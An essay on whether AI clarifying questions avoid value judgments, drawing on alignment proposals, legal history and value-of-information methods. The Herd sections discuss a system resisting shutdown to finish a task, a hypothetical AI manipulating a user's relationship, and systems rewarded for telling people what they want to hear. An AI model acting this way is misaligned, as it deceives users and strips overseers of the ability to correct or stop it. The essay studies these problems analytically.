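# Clarifying Questions as a Way to Avoid Interpretive Value Judgments

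## What asking is supposed to avoid, and the decisions it still requires

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. A clarifying question is one the system asks its principal to find out what an instruction means or to fill in something the instruction left out. People mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which often allows several readings (possible meanings specific enough to act on). The system can pick a reading itself, or it can ask. Asking appeals to people who worry about machines acting on values that nobody chose for them, because if the principal picks the reading, the values in the result seem to be the principal's own. It is harder to establish that they are, because somebody has to decide that a question is needed and then write it.

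Suppose the director of a housing charity tells an AI assistant to "reorder the waiting list fairly". The assistant can see the names, application dates and notes for each household. "Fairly" could mean longest wait first, greatest need first, or a lottery that gives every household the same chance. One couple on the list applied six years ago and live in a damp but secure flat. A mother who applied in the spring sleeps in her car with two children. Ordering by application date would put the couple first, while ordering by need would put the mother first. With a lottery, either might get housing, or both might wait for years.

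All three methods are respectable. *Waiting List Administration* (2012), a notice from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), asks public housing agencies to treat applicants equitably but leaves much of the method to them. An agency may give preference to some applicants based on local housing needs, and it may order applicants with the same preference by date and time of application or by a random draw. HUD warns that date order can disadvantage applicants with disabilities, especially where the list opens only occasionally, and that a draw greatly reduces the need for special arrangements to correct this. A small charity may not fall under these rules, but it faces the same choice.

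### Unclear words and unmade choices

An ambiguous instruction can be read in two or more ways. An underspecified instruction leaves out something needed to carry it out as the principal wants. The director's instruction is ambiguous because "fairly" has more than one reading. It is also underspecified because she has not said whether the new order takes effect today or goes to the board as a draft, and interpreting "fairly" would not reveal which she wants.

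Researchers define "ambiguous" and "underspecified" differently. *LHAW* (2026), a method for making test tasks for AI agents, distinguishes them roughly as follows: an ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer, while nobody can complete an underspecified request without the missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test for AI agents, applies the distinction separately to a task's goal and its context, so a request can have a clear goal and still leave open which file it concerns. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguity as one kind of underspecification. Its classification also includes expressions whose general meaning is clear but whose specific reading depends on the reader's perspective. "Fairly" is one of these, since everyone at the charity knows roughly what the word means but they would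 still disagree about the list.

The director's intention matters more than which label her words deserve. Perhaps she meant need-first, because the board voted for it last month. Then the assistant is uncertain about a fact that the board's minutes might settle without troubling her. But if she wrote "fairly" because it sounded right and never chose a meaning, there is no such fact to find in the minutes or anywhere else. In *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, the legal scholar Solum (2010) calls this condition in legal texts "irreducible ambiguity". Sometimes the evidence about context is too thin to decide between two senses, and sometimes no fact makes either one right. Drafters who cannot agree may even choose loose wording on purpose and leave the dispute for someone else to settle later, and a director with a divided board might do the same.

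She might also want the assistant to work out what fairness requires. In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books about President Nixon's view of the courts, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but if a child later convinced him that one of them was wrong, he would say that his instruction had covered the case all along. He had appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children to develop a conception of it, meaning a particular theory of what fairness demands. They are not free to do as they like, because they can get it wrong. A parent who lists rulings on the hard cases instead lays down his own conception. If the director meant to delegate in Dworkin's sense, asking which reading she "meant" returns work she had hoped the assistant would do, though she may not have noticed that the work included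 setting housing policy.

The same question therefore collects a fact if the director has already decided, but if she hasn't, it makes her decide on the spot, perhaps among options that somebody else wrote. Forming a preference during an interaction, rather than reporting one already held, is called preference construction.

### When choosing a reading is a value judgment

An interpretive value judgment is a choice between readings that depends on what the interpreter thinks matters, and not only on facts about what the principal meant. It can be hard to distinguish from using values as evidence of what the principal meant. Solum gives the example of someone who says "I would kill for some ice cream". Listeners reject the literal reading partly because killing is wrong, which makes it unlikely that the speaker meant it. If the speaker had killed for ice cream before, the literal reading would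 become plausible, even though killing would be just as wrong. An assistant that reasons "housing charities usually care most about need, so the director probably means need" is using values as evidence. One that reasons "need-first is the fairest rule, so I will use it" has made an interpretive value judgment.

An assistant probably needs some grasp of the principal's values in either case. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that a system may need a robust understanding of human preferences and values just to grasp what someone intends. For example, an assistant that doesn't know what housing charities are for will guess badly.

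Suppose the assistant does not ask. It sorts by date of application because the date column is complete and the notes on need are patchy. This puts the couple ahead of the mother, though nobody has argued that waiting time matters more than need. If nothing in the records suggested that the director meant date order, then something other than her meaning decided the order, perhaps convenience or a leaning from the assistant's training. What the assistant "thinks matters" here means whatever in the system, or in its makers' choices, tips it towards one reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the written principles that developers use to train models. Under a rule to "minimize harm", a model could count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and it might switch between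 the two unpredictably.

An assistant can choose silently without making a value judgment. If it sorts by need because it found the board's vote in the minutes, it is relying on a fact. But the director cannot tell from the spreadsheet whether the assistant relied on a fact or on its own value judgment, and may mistake date order for routine sorting.

### The case for asking

The director has the authority to order the waiting list because the board appointed her and can remove her, whereas nobody appointed the assistant. A similar argument applies to expert advice to governments. In *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, Roussos (2023) describes what he calls the neutral advisor ideal, in which scientists supply information while officials supply the values and make the decisions. The democratic defence of this ideal is that nobody elected the scientists, whose values may not resemble the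 public's. On this view, it is a defect for the wrong party to make a choice, even a good one. An assistant that guesses the list should be ordered by need has therefore made the director's decision for her, even if she would have chosen the same order.

She also knows things the assistant cannot look up. She may have told the couple in person that they are next, or a donor may have given money on the understanding that families with children come first. The assistant cannot infer such things from a spreadsheet, and it may not realize that anything is missing.

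The director can also answer for the result. If the couple ask why a family who applied in the spring moved in before them, she can defend the policy, or admit a mistake and change it. HUD's rules require something similar. An agency that uses a lottery or a preference to decide who joins its waiting list must describe the method in its plans and state it in the public notice when the list opens. An assistant can give a justification when asked, but no board can hold it to that justification.

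Ordinary working life also supports the practice, since employees given an unclear instruction try to find out what their supervisor meant. In *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is*, Sunstein (2015) argues that they do this because it makes the relationship work, not because the nature of interpretation demands it. His wider thesis, about constitutional law, is that every method of interpretation involves normative judgment, including the judgment that one should defer to somebody else's values. Asking the director is therefore not neutral, because it takes a position on who ought to decide. That position is easy to defend for the waiting list, but it would be much harder to defend if she wanted families of one religion at the bottom. Gabriel points out more generally that a principal can express a harmful or misinformed intention perfectly clearly.

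### Three decisions that remain

Even if the assistant is willing to ask, someone still has to decide whether and when to ask, which interpretations to offer, and how to word and order them. The assistant may make these decisions in the moment, or its makers may have made them in advance through training and written rules. The director usually has no part in them before the question reaches her.

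Almost every instruction leaves something open, so the assistant has to decide whether to ask. It could ask what "fairly" means, but also how to break ties, whether a lapsed application counts, and what to call the new file. If it asks the director forty questions, she will do the job herself. The assistant therefore has to weigh the time, effort and delay of each question on the same scale as the value of the result. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tie the decision to how much a user prizes speed over care and to whether one reading is much more likely than the others. Both take judgment. An assistant that treats date order as the obvious meaning of "fairly" won't ask about it, and so will apply its own view of fairness without checking. A system can calculate whether a question is worth asking, but someone has to supply the numbers, including how bad it is to house the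 couple before the mother. It also matters when the assistant asks, because once the charity has written to the households near the top of the list, changing the order would mean disappointing people. One answer may not be enough either, since "greatest need" also has to be interpreted, and each clarification could require another.

The assistant also has to decide which options to offer. Suppose it asks, "Do you want the longest wait first, or the greatest need first?" The director freely picks need, and the record will show that she chose, but she may never learn that a lottery was also an option. The assistant may have left it out because lotteries seem frivolous, which is a view about fairness. Or it may have predicted that a charity would never agree to one, but predictions of this sort can involve value judgments too. Roussos gives an example from early 2020, when the British government's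 scientific advisers on Covid-19 discussed restrictions on travel and movement. They called the measures "draconian" and dropped them from early consideration, a judgment tied to a forecast of what the public would tolerate.

A natural remedy is to offer more options. The political scientist Roger Pielke, whom Roussos discusses, wants advisers to widen the range instead of narrowing it. Roussos sympathises but thinks complete neutrality is practically impossible, because most problems have too many possible options and somebody must decide which are feasible enough to mention. The options for the waiting list multiply quickly. The charity could put need first and choose between households in equal need by lottery or by date order, and it could reserve a share of its homes for each method. The assistant could avoid the menu altogether and ask, "What do you mean by fairly?" The director would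 then have to think of the readings herself, which is more work for her, and she may think only of the method the charity used last year.

Wording can bias a question even when it offers the same readings. "Should people who have waited for years keep their places, or should newer applicants overtake them?" makes need-first sound like queue-jumping, while "Should families in danger come first, or should the list stay in date order?" makes date order sound heartless. The lottery sounds better as "an equal chance for everyone" than as "a random draw". A reading may also gain from being listed first or marked as the assistant's default. In theory, the description of the options should not change a decision-maker's choice. Roussos notes that in practice it does for people with limited time and partial understanding, and that a description can fail by leaving out what matters or burying it in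 detail.

Bad wording can turn a clarifying question into a permission request, which calls for the principal to approve a specific action rather than explain what an instruction means. "Shall I sort the list by date of application and save it?" is an example. The director may well say yes, thinking the question is about saving the file.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that asking avoids interpretive value judgments has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that asking removes the interpreter's values from the result, while the weak version is that it reduces their influence or makes it visible.

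The missing lottery already counts against the strong claim, and *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) offers a philosophical reason to expect similar problems generally. Suppose someone about to cross a road asks an expert whether she can make it before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will come and weigh the harm of a collision against the value of getting across. He may be unable to tell how much the estimate and the weighing each contributed to his answer. Winsberg concludes that values cannot, in practice, be "packaged for transfer" to someone else. The assistant faces the same difficulty when it tries to help. Before it can tell the director that need-first would move forty households up the list, it must decide how a damp flat compares with a car.

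The argument's scope is open to dispute. It concerns what people can do in practice, and it relies on treating values as weighted preferences over outcomes. Other philosophers of science use looser notions of values, which make values easier to pass along. Three named rules for ordering a list are also easier to pass along than an expert's feel for a truck. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored the idea that scientists should bring the people affected directly into decisions about method, which looks more like asking earlier and more often than like staying silent.

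The weak claim can also fail, and either half of it can hold without the other. The question without the lottery reduces the assistant's influence over the choice between waiting time and need, but hides its influence over everything else. An assistant that sorts by date and adds a note, "I took fairly to mean longest wait first; need or a lottery would give a different order", makes its reading visible without asking anything. A question could even leave the director worse off than a silent choice would, because she is less likely to challenge a list she believes she chose than one she was simply given.

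The next eight cases, from a proposal for safe AI to the rules AI companies write for their models, test both claims. The strong claim fails in any case where the asker's own values shape the outcome through the question's timing, options or wording. Testing the weak claim requires comparing what the principal gets after a question with what they would have gotten if the asker had chosen for them without asking. The weak claim may hold for a coding agent and fail for a shopping assistant.

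## The proposal to build AI that does what is meant and checks

If the director dislikes her new waiting list, she can have the assistant sort it again tomorrow. Some researchers would also rely on clarifying questions in machines whose mistakes could be much harder to undo. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) proposes building this habit into artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own learning. He would give it the goal he calls "do what I mean and check", whereas most discussion of how to make such a system safe concerns giving it human values.

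### The goal and the good employee

The system's only goal would be to keep taking instructions from its principal and carrying them out as the principal meant them. Herd contrasts this with a system that learns what people want and supplies it, whereas his would learn only what people tend to mean by what they say. It would not have the goal of being helpful, because then it would decide what counts as help. Since its goal also covers future instructions, the system would have a reason not to carry out one instruction in a way that prevents it from following later ones.

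He illustrates this with an imaginary perfect employee. When asked to prepare some reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. When told to increase sales of one product, they reject any strategy that would take those sales from another of the company's products. When told to create a European division, they consult the boss before making commitments, because each plan would close off different opportunities. Even if they are quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking.

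Only some of this is clarification. The employee who repeats back the list of reports is checking that they understood the instruction. The employee who asks about the vacation is asking permission, because they already know what the boss wants but leave the decision to the boss. In the sales example, the employee asks nothing. They guess that the boss "might not want" the other product to suffer, and use that guess about the boss's values as evidence of what the instruction meant. So even the ideal employee settles many questions without asking. Much of their skill is knowing which ones to raise, and a machine would need that skill too.

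Herd recommends instructing the machine to check before doing anything consequential, and having internal reviews that predict what an action would lead to. Before relying on the machine, the principal should also ask how it would interpret various commands, and ask again as it becomes more capable. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and thought this might be enough if the principal was very diligent. A system that acted on its first reading and misunderstood one instruction in ten would be dangerous, so safety depends heavily on these checks, and the principal has to do much of the checking.

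### Putting off ethics

A sovereign AGI, one that acts on its own values and takes no orders, would need the right values from the start. Herd doubts that anyone is close to knowing what such a system should do far into the future, or could specify it precisely enough. The people in charge of an instruction-following system could decide what it should do as they went along. They could first ask for advances that almost everyone wants and leave the harder questions for a long period of reflection. If something went wrong, they could tell the system to stop and then re-engineer it.

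All this takes time, and Herd says his approach would be much less workable in a fast takeoff. He expects a relatively slow one, with months or years between near-human and superhuman intelligence. He also thinks pausing AGI development would probably be wiser than building AGI of either kind.

The proposal avoids having to solve ethics before launch, but only by leaving ethical decisions to the principal. The AI would serve a cruel principal as carefully as a kind one, and would ask both clarifying questions. Herd acknowledges this and worries that vicious people seem to be over-represented among leaders. He thinks the most likely outcome is that researchers solve the technical problem and society then fails to handle the result.

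### What Herd revised in 2025

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) considered the approach harder than he had first thought, but also more likely to be the one developers would try. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and would probably not release a model that often failed to. But they also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict. Herd also expects AGI to have memory. A system that reasons about how to interpret its goals and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing those goals. If it starts with several conflicting goals, its eventual goals are hard to predict.

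Another problem is getting the system to stop. Current training rewards a system for fulfilling the last instruction it received. A capable system told to fetch coffee then has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or giving it a different task, since either would leave the coffee unfetched. Herd's best fix is to make accepting the next instruction more important than completing the current one. But a system that has shut down can't accept instructions, so this priority gives it a new reason to resist shutdown. He therefore suggests standing instructions in order of priority: first, shut down if told to; second, remain open to future instructions; third, carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", though one that developers might well try.

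An optional addition to his top-ranked instruction would also have the system shut down if there were more than an X chance that the principal would want it to. He doesn't specify X, so someone would have to choose it. The system would also have to guess at wishes the principal had not expressed, and checking was supposed to reduce the need for such guesses.

Herd also raises problems that clarification would not solve. The system has to know who its principal is, even when impostors imitate them, and what to do when several principals disagree. If many people controlled such systems, some would give foolish or malicious orders. One commenter argues that a system serving one user must also weigh the harm to everyone else, which requires it to understand human values and apply them well. Herd replies that he expects developers to keep instruction-following dominant, but concedes that they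 might try a mixture.

In 2024, "do what I mean and check" named the system's central goal, but in the 2025 post it is an instruction that a principal could give an instruction-following system. The instruction is written in ordinary language, and the system has to interpret it like any other.

### The regress of clarification

Rogero's post *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, published on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, raises an objection centred on interpretation. "Intent alignment" here means getting an AI to do what its developers intend. His argument starts from the ambiguity of human language. Whenever an instruction is ambiguous, the AI must either use its own judgment or ask a human to clarify.

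An AI that uses its own judgment to interpret an instruction has to decide how much to do, how far to go and what trade-offs to accept in ways its developers would endorse. If it decides wrongly, even "optimize this processor" could lead to anything from a shoddy shortcut to an attempt to cover the Earth in processors.

If the AI asks the developers what they meant instead of resolving an ambiguity itself, their answer comes in natural language and contains new ambiguities, which the AI must again either resolve or ask about. It can't go on asking forever, so it has to choose a point to stop and act where it isn't gravely mistaken about what the developers intended. To choose that point, it needs a good idea of what they care about, which is what it was trying to learn by asking.

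Rogero thinks the AI would also have to anticipate how its developers would settle conflicts between their instructions. Almost any two instructions conflict somewhere, as when developers want code that is both fast and easy to maintain. The AI must also refuse a request that it understands perfectly if the consequences would be horrible by the developers' own standards. An AI that could do all this would in effect be carrying out its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If the AI falls short of that, Rogero expects its aims to diverge from the developers' wishes by the time it can do alignment research better than the best humans. He therefore thinks intent alignment would either turn into value alignment or fail, though he presents this as a confusion he would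 like someone to clear up.

Herd replied within hours, agreeing that long-term intent alignment is more or less incoherent because people have few long-term intentions. He meant only short-term intent, which amounts to following instructions as the person giving them intended. He had drawn the same distinction a year earlier in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), where he argued that such a system needs only someone's short-term preferences or instructions, not a definition of their values.

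Rogero answered that the same sort of problem arises in the short term. If a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel through which the AI receives its orders, an AI that obeys him isn't following its developers' intent. An AI that ignores him must be working out what the real developers want by some other means, and Rogero finds it hard to distinguish an AI that can do this reliably from one that is aligned with them in the long term.

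Herd's reply means the housing charity's assistant no longer has to work out what the director will want in twenty years. But the regress also arises for short-term instructions. "Reorder the waiting list fairly" was ambiguous when she typed it, and if she never chose a meaning for "fairly", she has no short-term intent on that point for the assistant to follow.

The rejoinder is weaker than the original argument because it shifts from what an instruction means to who gave it. A bank clerk can spot a forged signature without knowing the customer's deepest values. Authenticating an AGI's principal may be very difficult, and Herd lists it among his unsolved problems, but it looks more like a security problem than a reason to give the system all of its principal's values.

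### How much judgment is left

The regress proves that answers alone cannot settle what a request means, because somebody has to decide whether the latest answer is clear enough, and any further answer would require the same decision. It does not follow, without additional assumptions, that the system needs full value alignment.

Suppose the assistant asks what "fairly" means and the director says "greatest need first". It asks what counts as need, and she says that people with no home come first, then people whose homes are making them ill, with the longest wait deciding within each group. She still hasn't said whether a friend's sofa or a car counts as a home. The question about the sofa can wait if nobody on the list is sleeping on one. But the assistant needs to ask about the car, because if it counts as a home, the mother could fall into the same group as the couple in the damp flat,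 and the couple, who applied six years ago, would go ahead of her. Once the director answers, every reading still open might produce the same list. If so, the assistant can stop asking, since it can see that the lists are identical without forming an opinion about the director's values.

In most jobs, some readings will still lead to slightly different results. One could reply to Rogero that the system may stop once the principal would not care about the differences, but the system has to judge that itself. It can't leave the judgment to the director without describing the differences to her, which would mean asking another question. Suppose two households applied on the same day and the assistant breaks the tie alphabetically. This looks like a clerical detail, but if only one flat is free, the household whose name comes later in the alphabet doesn't get it. If the assistant wrongly decides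 that the director wouldn't care, she won't know that it skipped a question.

The strong claim, that asking removes the interpreter's values, therefore fails here. The weak claim holds up better, because the director has chosen need over waiting time, said what need means and decided about the car. She might have settled none of these if the assistant had guessed.

The assistant also needs only a fairly rough idea of what she cares about. It has to know that she minds who gets the flat and doesn't mind what the new file is called, but not what she would think about justice after centuries of reflection. When it can't tell whether she would care, it can ask, which takes her a minute. The danger is that it will be confident she wouldn't care when she would, and so not ask.

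A deeper model of the principal could even make matters worse. *The self-unalignment problem*, a 2023 essay about people whose own wishes conflict, imagines someone asking an AI to pick a holiday destination for them and their partner. The AI works out that, after enough reflection, the person would want to end the relationship, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up, whereas Herd's good employee would have asked about the hotel before booking it.

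However, bigger jobs require more judgment. A commenter on Herd's 2024 post about the two kinds of alignment argues that they lie on a continuum. In this view, the more common sense a system has about what its principal means, the closer it comes to serving that person's deep values, and at the limit the two are the same. The commenter seems right about the direction. Two readings of "create a European division" could differ in thousands of ways that the boss never thought to mention, and telling which differences matter takes much more knowledge of the boss than sorting a list does.

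But most jobs are far from that limit. Whether an imperfect grasp of the principal's values is good enough depends largely on whether the principal can notice and reverse mistakes. Rogero thinks that even a somewhat superintelligent system that was 98% aligned would kill everyone. Herd expects a slow takeoff to leave time for people to catch errors while the system is still too weak for them to be deadly. They disagree about how recoverable mistakes will be, which the regress can't settle.

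Herd's advice to question the system beforehand offers some protection. The director could describe an imaginary instruction and have the assistant list what it would ask about and what it would decide alone. If "how to break ties" appeared in the second group, she could object before any household lost a flat. This tests only the cases she thinks of, and it relies on the assistant answering honestly. A commenter on the 2024 proposal points out that people may reward a system in training for saying what they want to hear, particularly on questions where nobody can quickly check the answer. The principal may also find it hard to tell the system's good advice from manipulation.

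### Deciding in advance when to stop

The principal could instead set the stopping rule before the work begins. Herd's own rule, to check before doing anything consequential, leaves most of the judgment with the system, which has to decide what is consequential. The director could write a more exact rule, such as "Ask me before you move any household more than ten places." That takes much less interpretation, but the assistant would still have to decide whether it has moved the other households if it adds a new applicant at the top and they each drop one place.

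The bigger weakness of an exact rule is that it can be clear and still miss what matters. Swapping the first two households on the list moves each by only one place, but if one flat is free, the swap decides who gets a home. A limit of three questions would fail similarly whenever the fourth was the important one. The director can add exceptions only for cases she foresees.

She may also be inconsistent about when she wants to be asked. On Monday she tells the assistant to stop bothering her, and on Friday she is furious that it didn't mention the tie. *The self-unalignment problem* warns that appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences can simply "move the problem up a meta level". Even so, a rule she wrote has an advantage over one built into the assistant, because she chose the threshold and can change it. Users have much less say in the rules AI companies write about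 when their models should ask.

Revolutionary France tried a rule of this kind on its judges. On 5 July 1790, the National Assembly debated what courts should do with an unclear law (Barnave, Bouchotte and colleagues, *Discussion de l'article 12 du nouveau projet sur l'ordre judiciaire*). Many deputies remembered how the old royal courts had used their objections to hold up legislation, and they wanted to keep judges from making law. Prieur argued that a judge who rules on a case no law covers has in effect written a law. Garat warned that forbidding this would paralyse justice. Fréteau added that judges had long used interpretation to avoid applying a 1534 law that condemned some thieves to the wheel, and that without this freedom they would leave prisoners waiting in jail. The Assembly forbade courts to make general rules and told them to apply to the legislature whenever they thought it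 necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This became article 12 of the law of 16–24 August 1790, and lawyers call the procedure the *référé législatif*. A history in the papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives also describes a compulsory version. If the Tribunal of Cassation, which reviewed judgments for errors of law, had quashed two rulings in a case and a third court ruled the same way again, the legislature had to interpret the law. The Constitution of 1795 required this after one quashed ruling instead of two.

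In 1801, Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues complained in *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* that courts sent litigants to the legislature every time they found the law missing or obscure. The litigants faced disastrous delays, then a law made after their dispute had begun and open to suspicion of bias, while private disputes threatened to overwhelm the legislature. Under Article 4 of the Civil Code, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces in its version of 5 March 1803, a judge who refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or insufficient could be prosecuted for denial of justice. Naples also had trouble with referral. According to Ferrara (2023), in *“Questi fantasmi”. Brevi considerazioni intorno allo strumento del référé législatif*, a royal order of 1774 told judges to refer new or very doubtful cases to the king, the cases piled up,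 and the kingdom abandoned the order in 1791. In France, compulsory referral went through several versions before a law of 1837 gave the Court of Cassation, successor to the Tribunal of Cassation, the final word on the legal point after a second appeal in the same case. Belgium had adopted its own form of legislative referral in 1832. Critics quoted by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives had objected that judges should be the ones to end lawsuits, and that the branches of the legislature might never agree on an answer.

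A charity director can answer a question in a minute, without a majority in two chambers, so an assistant can ask her much more often than a French judge could ask the legislature. But Portalis and the other drafters of the Civil Code had another reason for letting judges interpret. They feared the discretion of "a judge who can be overturned" less than that of an authority answerable to nobody. Likewise, the judgment an AI must still exercise after asking is easier to accept if the principal can overrule it afterwards. Herd's coffee example is a reason to doubt that a very capable system would allow this.

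## An assistant that calculates whether to ask

The charity's assistant can stop asking once the director would no longer care about what is still undecided, but so far it has had to judge this by feel. Decision theory gives it a way to calculate whether to ask. The assistant estimates how good the result would be if it acted now, and how good it would be if it first learned the answer to a question. The difference is the value of information. The assistant should ask if this value exceeds the burden of asking, measured on the same scale.

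The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, traces it to papers by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, and then to Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III, who used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. In 2026 two research groups built it into language-model assistants, so we can now see where the numbers come from.

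### Working out what a question is worth

The simpler version comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*. Their assistant lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and scores every available action against each one. Then it imagines asking a question. For each possible answer it revises the probabilities, picks the best action again and notes the expected score. The value of the question is the average of those scores, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the score of acting now:

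VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(after y) − V(now)

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer and p(y) is its probability. V is the expected score of the best action, given what the assistant believes at that point. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest remainder. If no question has a positive remainder, it acts. It repeats the calculation after every answer.

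Suppose the charity's assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to "fairly" meaning longest wait first and 0.2 to it meaning greatest need first. A list in the order the director meant is worth 10 points, and any other list is worth 0. Sorting by date is then worth 8 points on average, and sorting by need is worth 2. If the assistant asks, it will get the order right whatever she says and earn all 10 points. Asking therefore gains 2 points over sorting by date, and the assistant should ask if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than 2 points.

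Now suppose that sorting by date when she meant need scores −20, because a family might spend the winter in a car. The expected score for sorting by date falls to 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). That is still the best option without asking, but the question is now worth 6.

| | Every mistake scores 0 | Wrongly passing over the neediest scores −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by date now | 8 | 4 |
| Sort by need now | 2 | 2 |
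| Ask, then sort | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the question | 2 | 6 |
| Decision if asking costs 3 | Act | Ask |

If asking carries a penalty of 3, the assistant doesn't ask under the first scoring but does under the second, even though its beliefs about what the director meant are the same in both.

The scores also affect what the assistant does when it doesn't ask. If the probability of date order drops to 0.7 and the −20 for wrongly sorting by date stays the same, sorting by date is worth 1 and sorting by need is worth 3. If the director were on a long flight and the list had to go out, the assistant would sort by need, even though it thought she was more than twice as likely to mean date order. This is prudent if the −20 reflects how bad she would consider the mistake, but if it reflects the assistant's own view, the assistant has made an interpretive value judgment through its calculation.

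People seem to decide whether to ask in roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 118 people instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in kitchens with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenes had higher stakes, such as breaking down a door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences, but uncertainty had a larger effect. A second cabinet made people much readier to ask, but a third made no further difference, whereas a strict calculation would have drawn finer distinctions.

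### The game behind REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, the more ambitious system. It builds on the assistance game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, in which a user and an assistant take turns and share a payoff. The payoff depends on the user's intent, which the user knows and the assistant has to infer from what the user says and does. In REVOIR's version, the players exchange messages, and the payoff is the quality of the result minus burdens on the user, such as reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong thing.

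In theory, such an assistant has no values of its own. It gains only when the user does, and it asks questions only because it doesn't yet know what the user wants. This is close to a mathematical version of the strong claim about asking, since whatever decides between the readings is supposed to come from the user.

In the model, the human is assumed to have a goal that the assistant can discover. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes assistance games as collaborations in which "the human knows the goal" and the robot must work it out. If the director never chose a meaning for "fairly", the assistant has no meaning to discover, and the game has no move in which she chooses one.

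### From five readings to one decision

Solving an assistance game exactly is far too hard for open-ended conversation, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead and uses a language model to estimate each quantity. For an ambiguous question, the model first proposes up to five readings, each of which must lead to a different answer. It then rates each reading's fit with the conversation from 0 to 10, and REVOIR converts these scores into weights that add up to one.

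Next, the model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve a user holding each reading. The value of acting is the weighted average of these scores, minus any penalty for having to read the answer. To find the value of asking, the model writes five candidate questions and, for each one, the reply that a user holding each reading would give. After each reply, REVOIR reweights the readings, drafts a new answer and scores it. It averages the results for each question, subtracts penalties for having to read the question and write the reply, and keeps the best question. It asks that question if the value of doing so is higher than the value of acting.

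REVOIR also allows for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong result. Acting then yields information too, so a separate question may be unnecessary. Suppose that, under the first scoring of the waiting list, the director checks every list and each correction subtracts 1 point. Acting now is worth 8 without corrections, and the 0.2 chance of a wrong list that she corrects for a net 9 points adds 1.8, making 9.8. The assistant should therefore ask only if asking subtracts less than 0.2 points. If she notices only half the wrong lists, acting is worth 8.9 and the limit rises to 1.1.

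The chance that she will notice therefore matters a lot, and REVOIR estimates it rather crudely. It sets the probability of a correction at one minus the weight of the most likely reading, which gives 0.2 here. That is the chance that the list is wrong, according to the assistant's own beliefs, and it equals the chance of a correction only if the director catches every mistake. Someone who asks a factual question may easily spot a wrong answer, but a list in date order looks like routine sorting. By the time she sees the problem, the charity may have let the flat.

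### Less uncertainty, same decision

Many systems ask questions to reduce their uncertainty. Some keep asking until they are confident enough, while others choose whichever question should remove the most uncertainty. Both approaches can waste the user's time.

Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the director wants the new list as a spreadsheet or a PDF, and thinks the two equally likely. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is one bit for the file format and about 0.72 bits for the meaning of "fairly", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An assistant that asks whichever question reduces uncertainty most will ask about the format first. But the director can open either file, so her answer won't improve anything.

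An answer is valuable when at least one possible reply would lead the assistant to do something different and better. Evidence that raises the probability of date order from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the assistant better informed, but the assistant would have sorted by date anyway. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if its answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission requests, like the good employee's question about the boss's vacation, can still have value because their answers can change what the assistant has authority to do.

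Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that reducing uncertainty is a special case of their method. If REVOIR scores an outcome only by how much probability the assistant places on the true reading, the value of a question becomes its expected information gain. They built this variant, called REIGN, to test the effect of the scoring. Both versions answered ambiguous questions using Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 1. REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55, after an average of 5.6 questions. REIGN asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54.

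REVOIR mainly saves users effort, and the difference in quality is slight. When users could correct mistakes, REIGN scored a little higher, 0.58 to 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed 3.6.

### How well the calculations worked

The ambiguous questions came from CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 queries with several valid readings each. One example is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", since there are several versions of the film. The experimenters had a language model play the user and gave it one reading as its true intent. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, answering straight away scored 0.49, and paraphrasing the reference answer scored 0.62. REVOIR scored 0.55, closing roughly half that gap. A cruder method, which sampled 20 replies and took a majority vote on whether to ask, scored 0.56 but required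 the model to read and write more than three times as much text in total.

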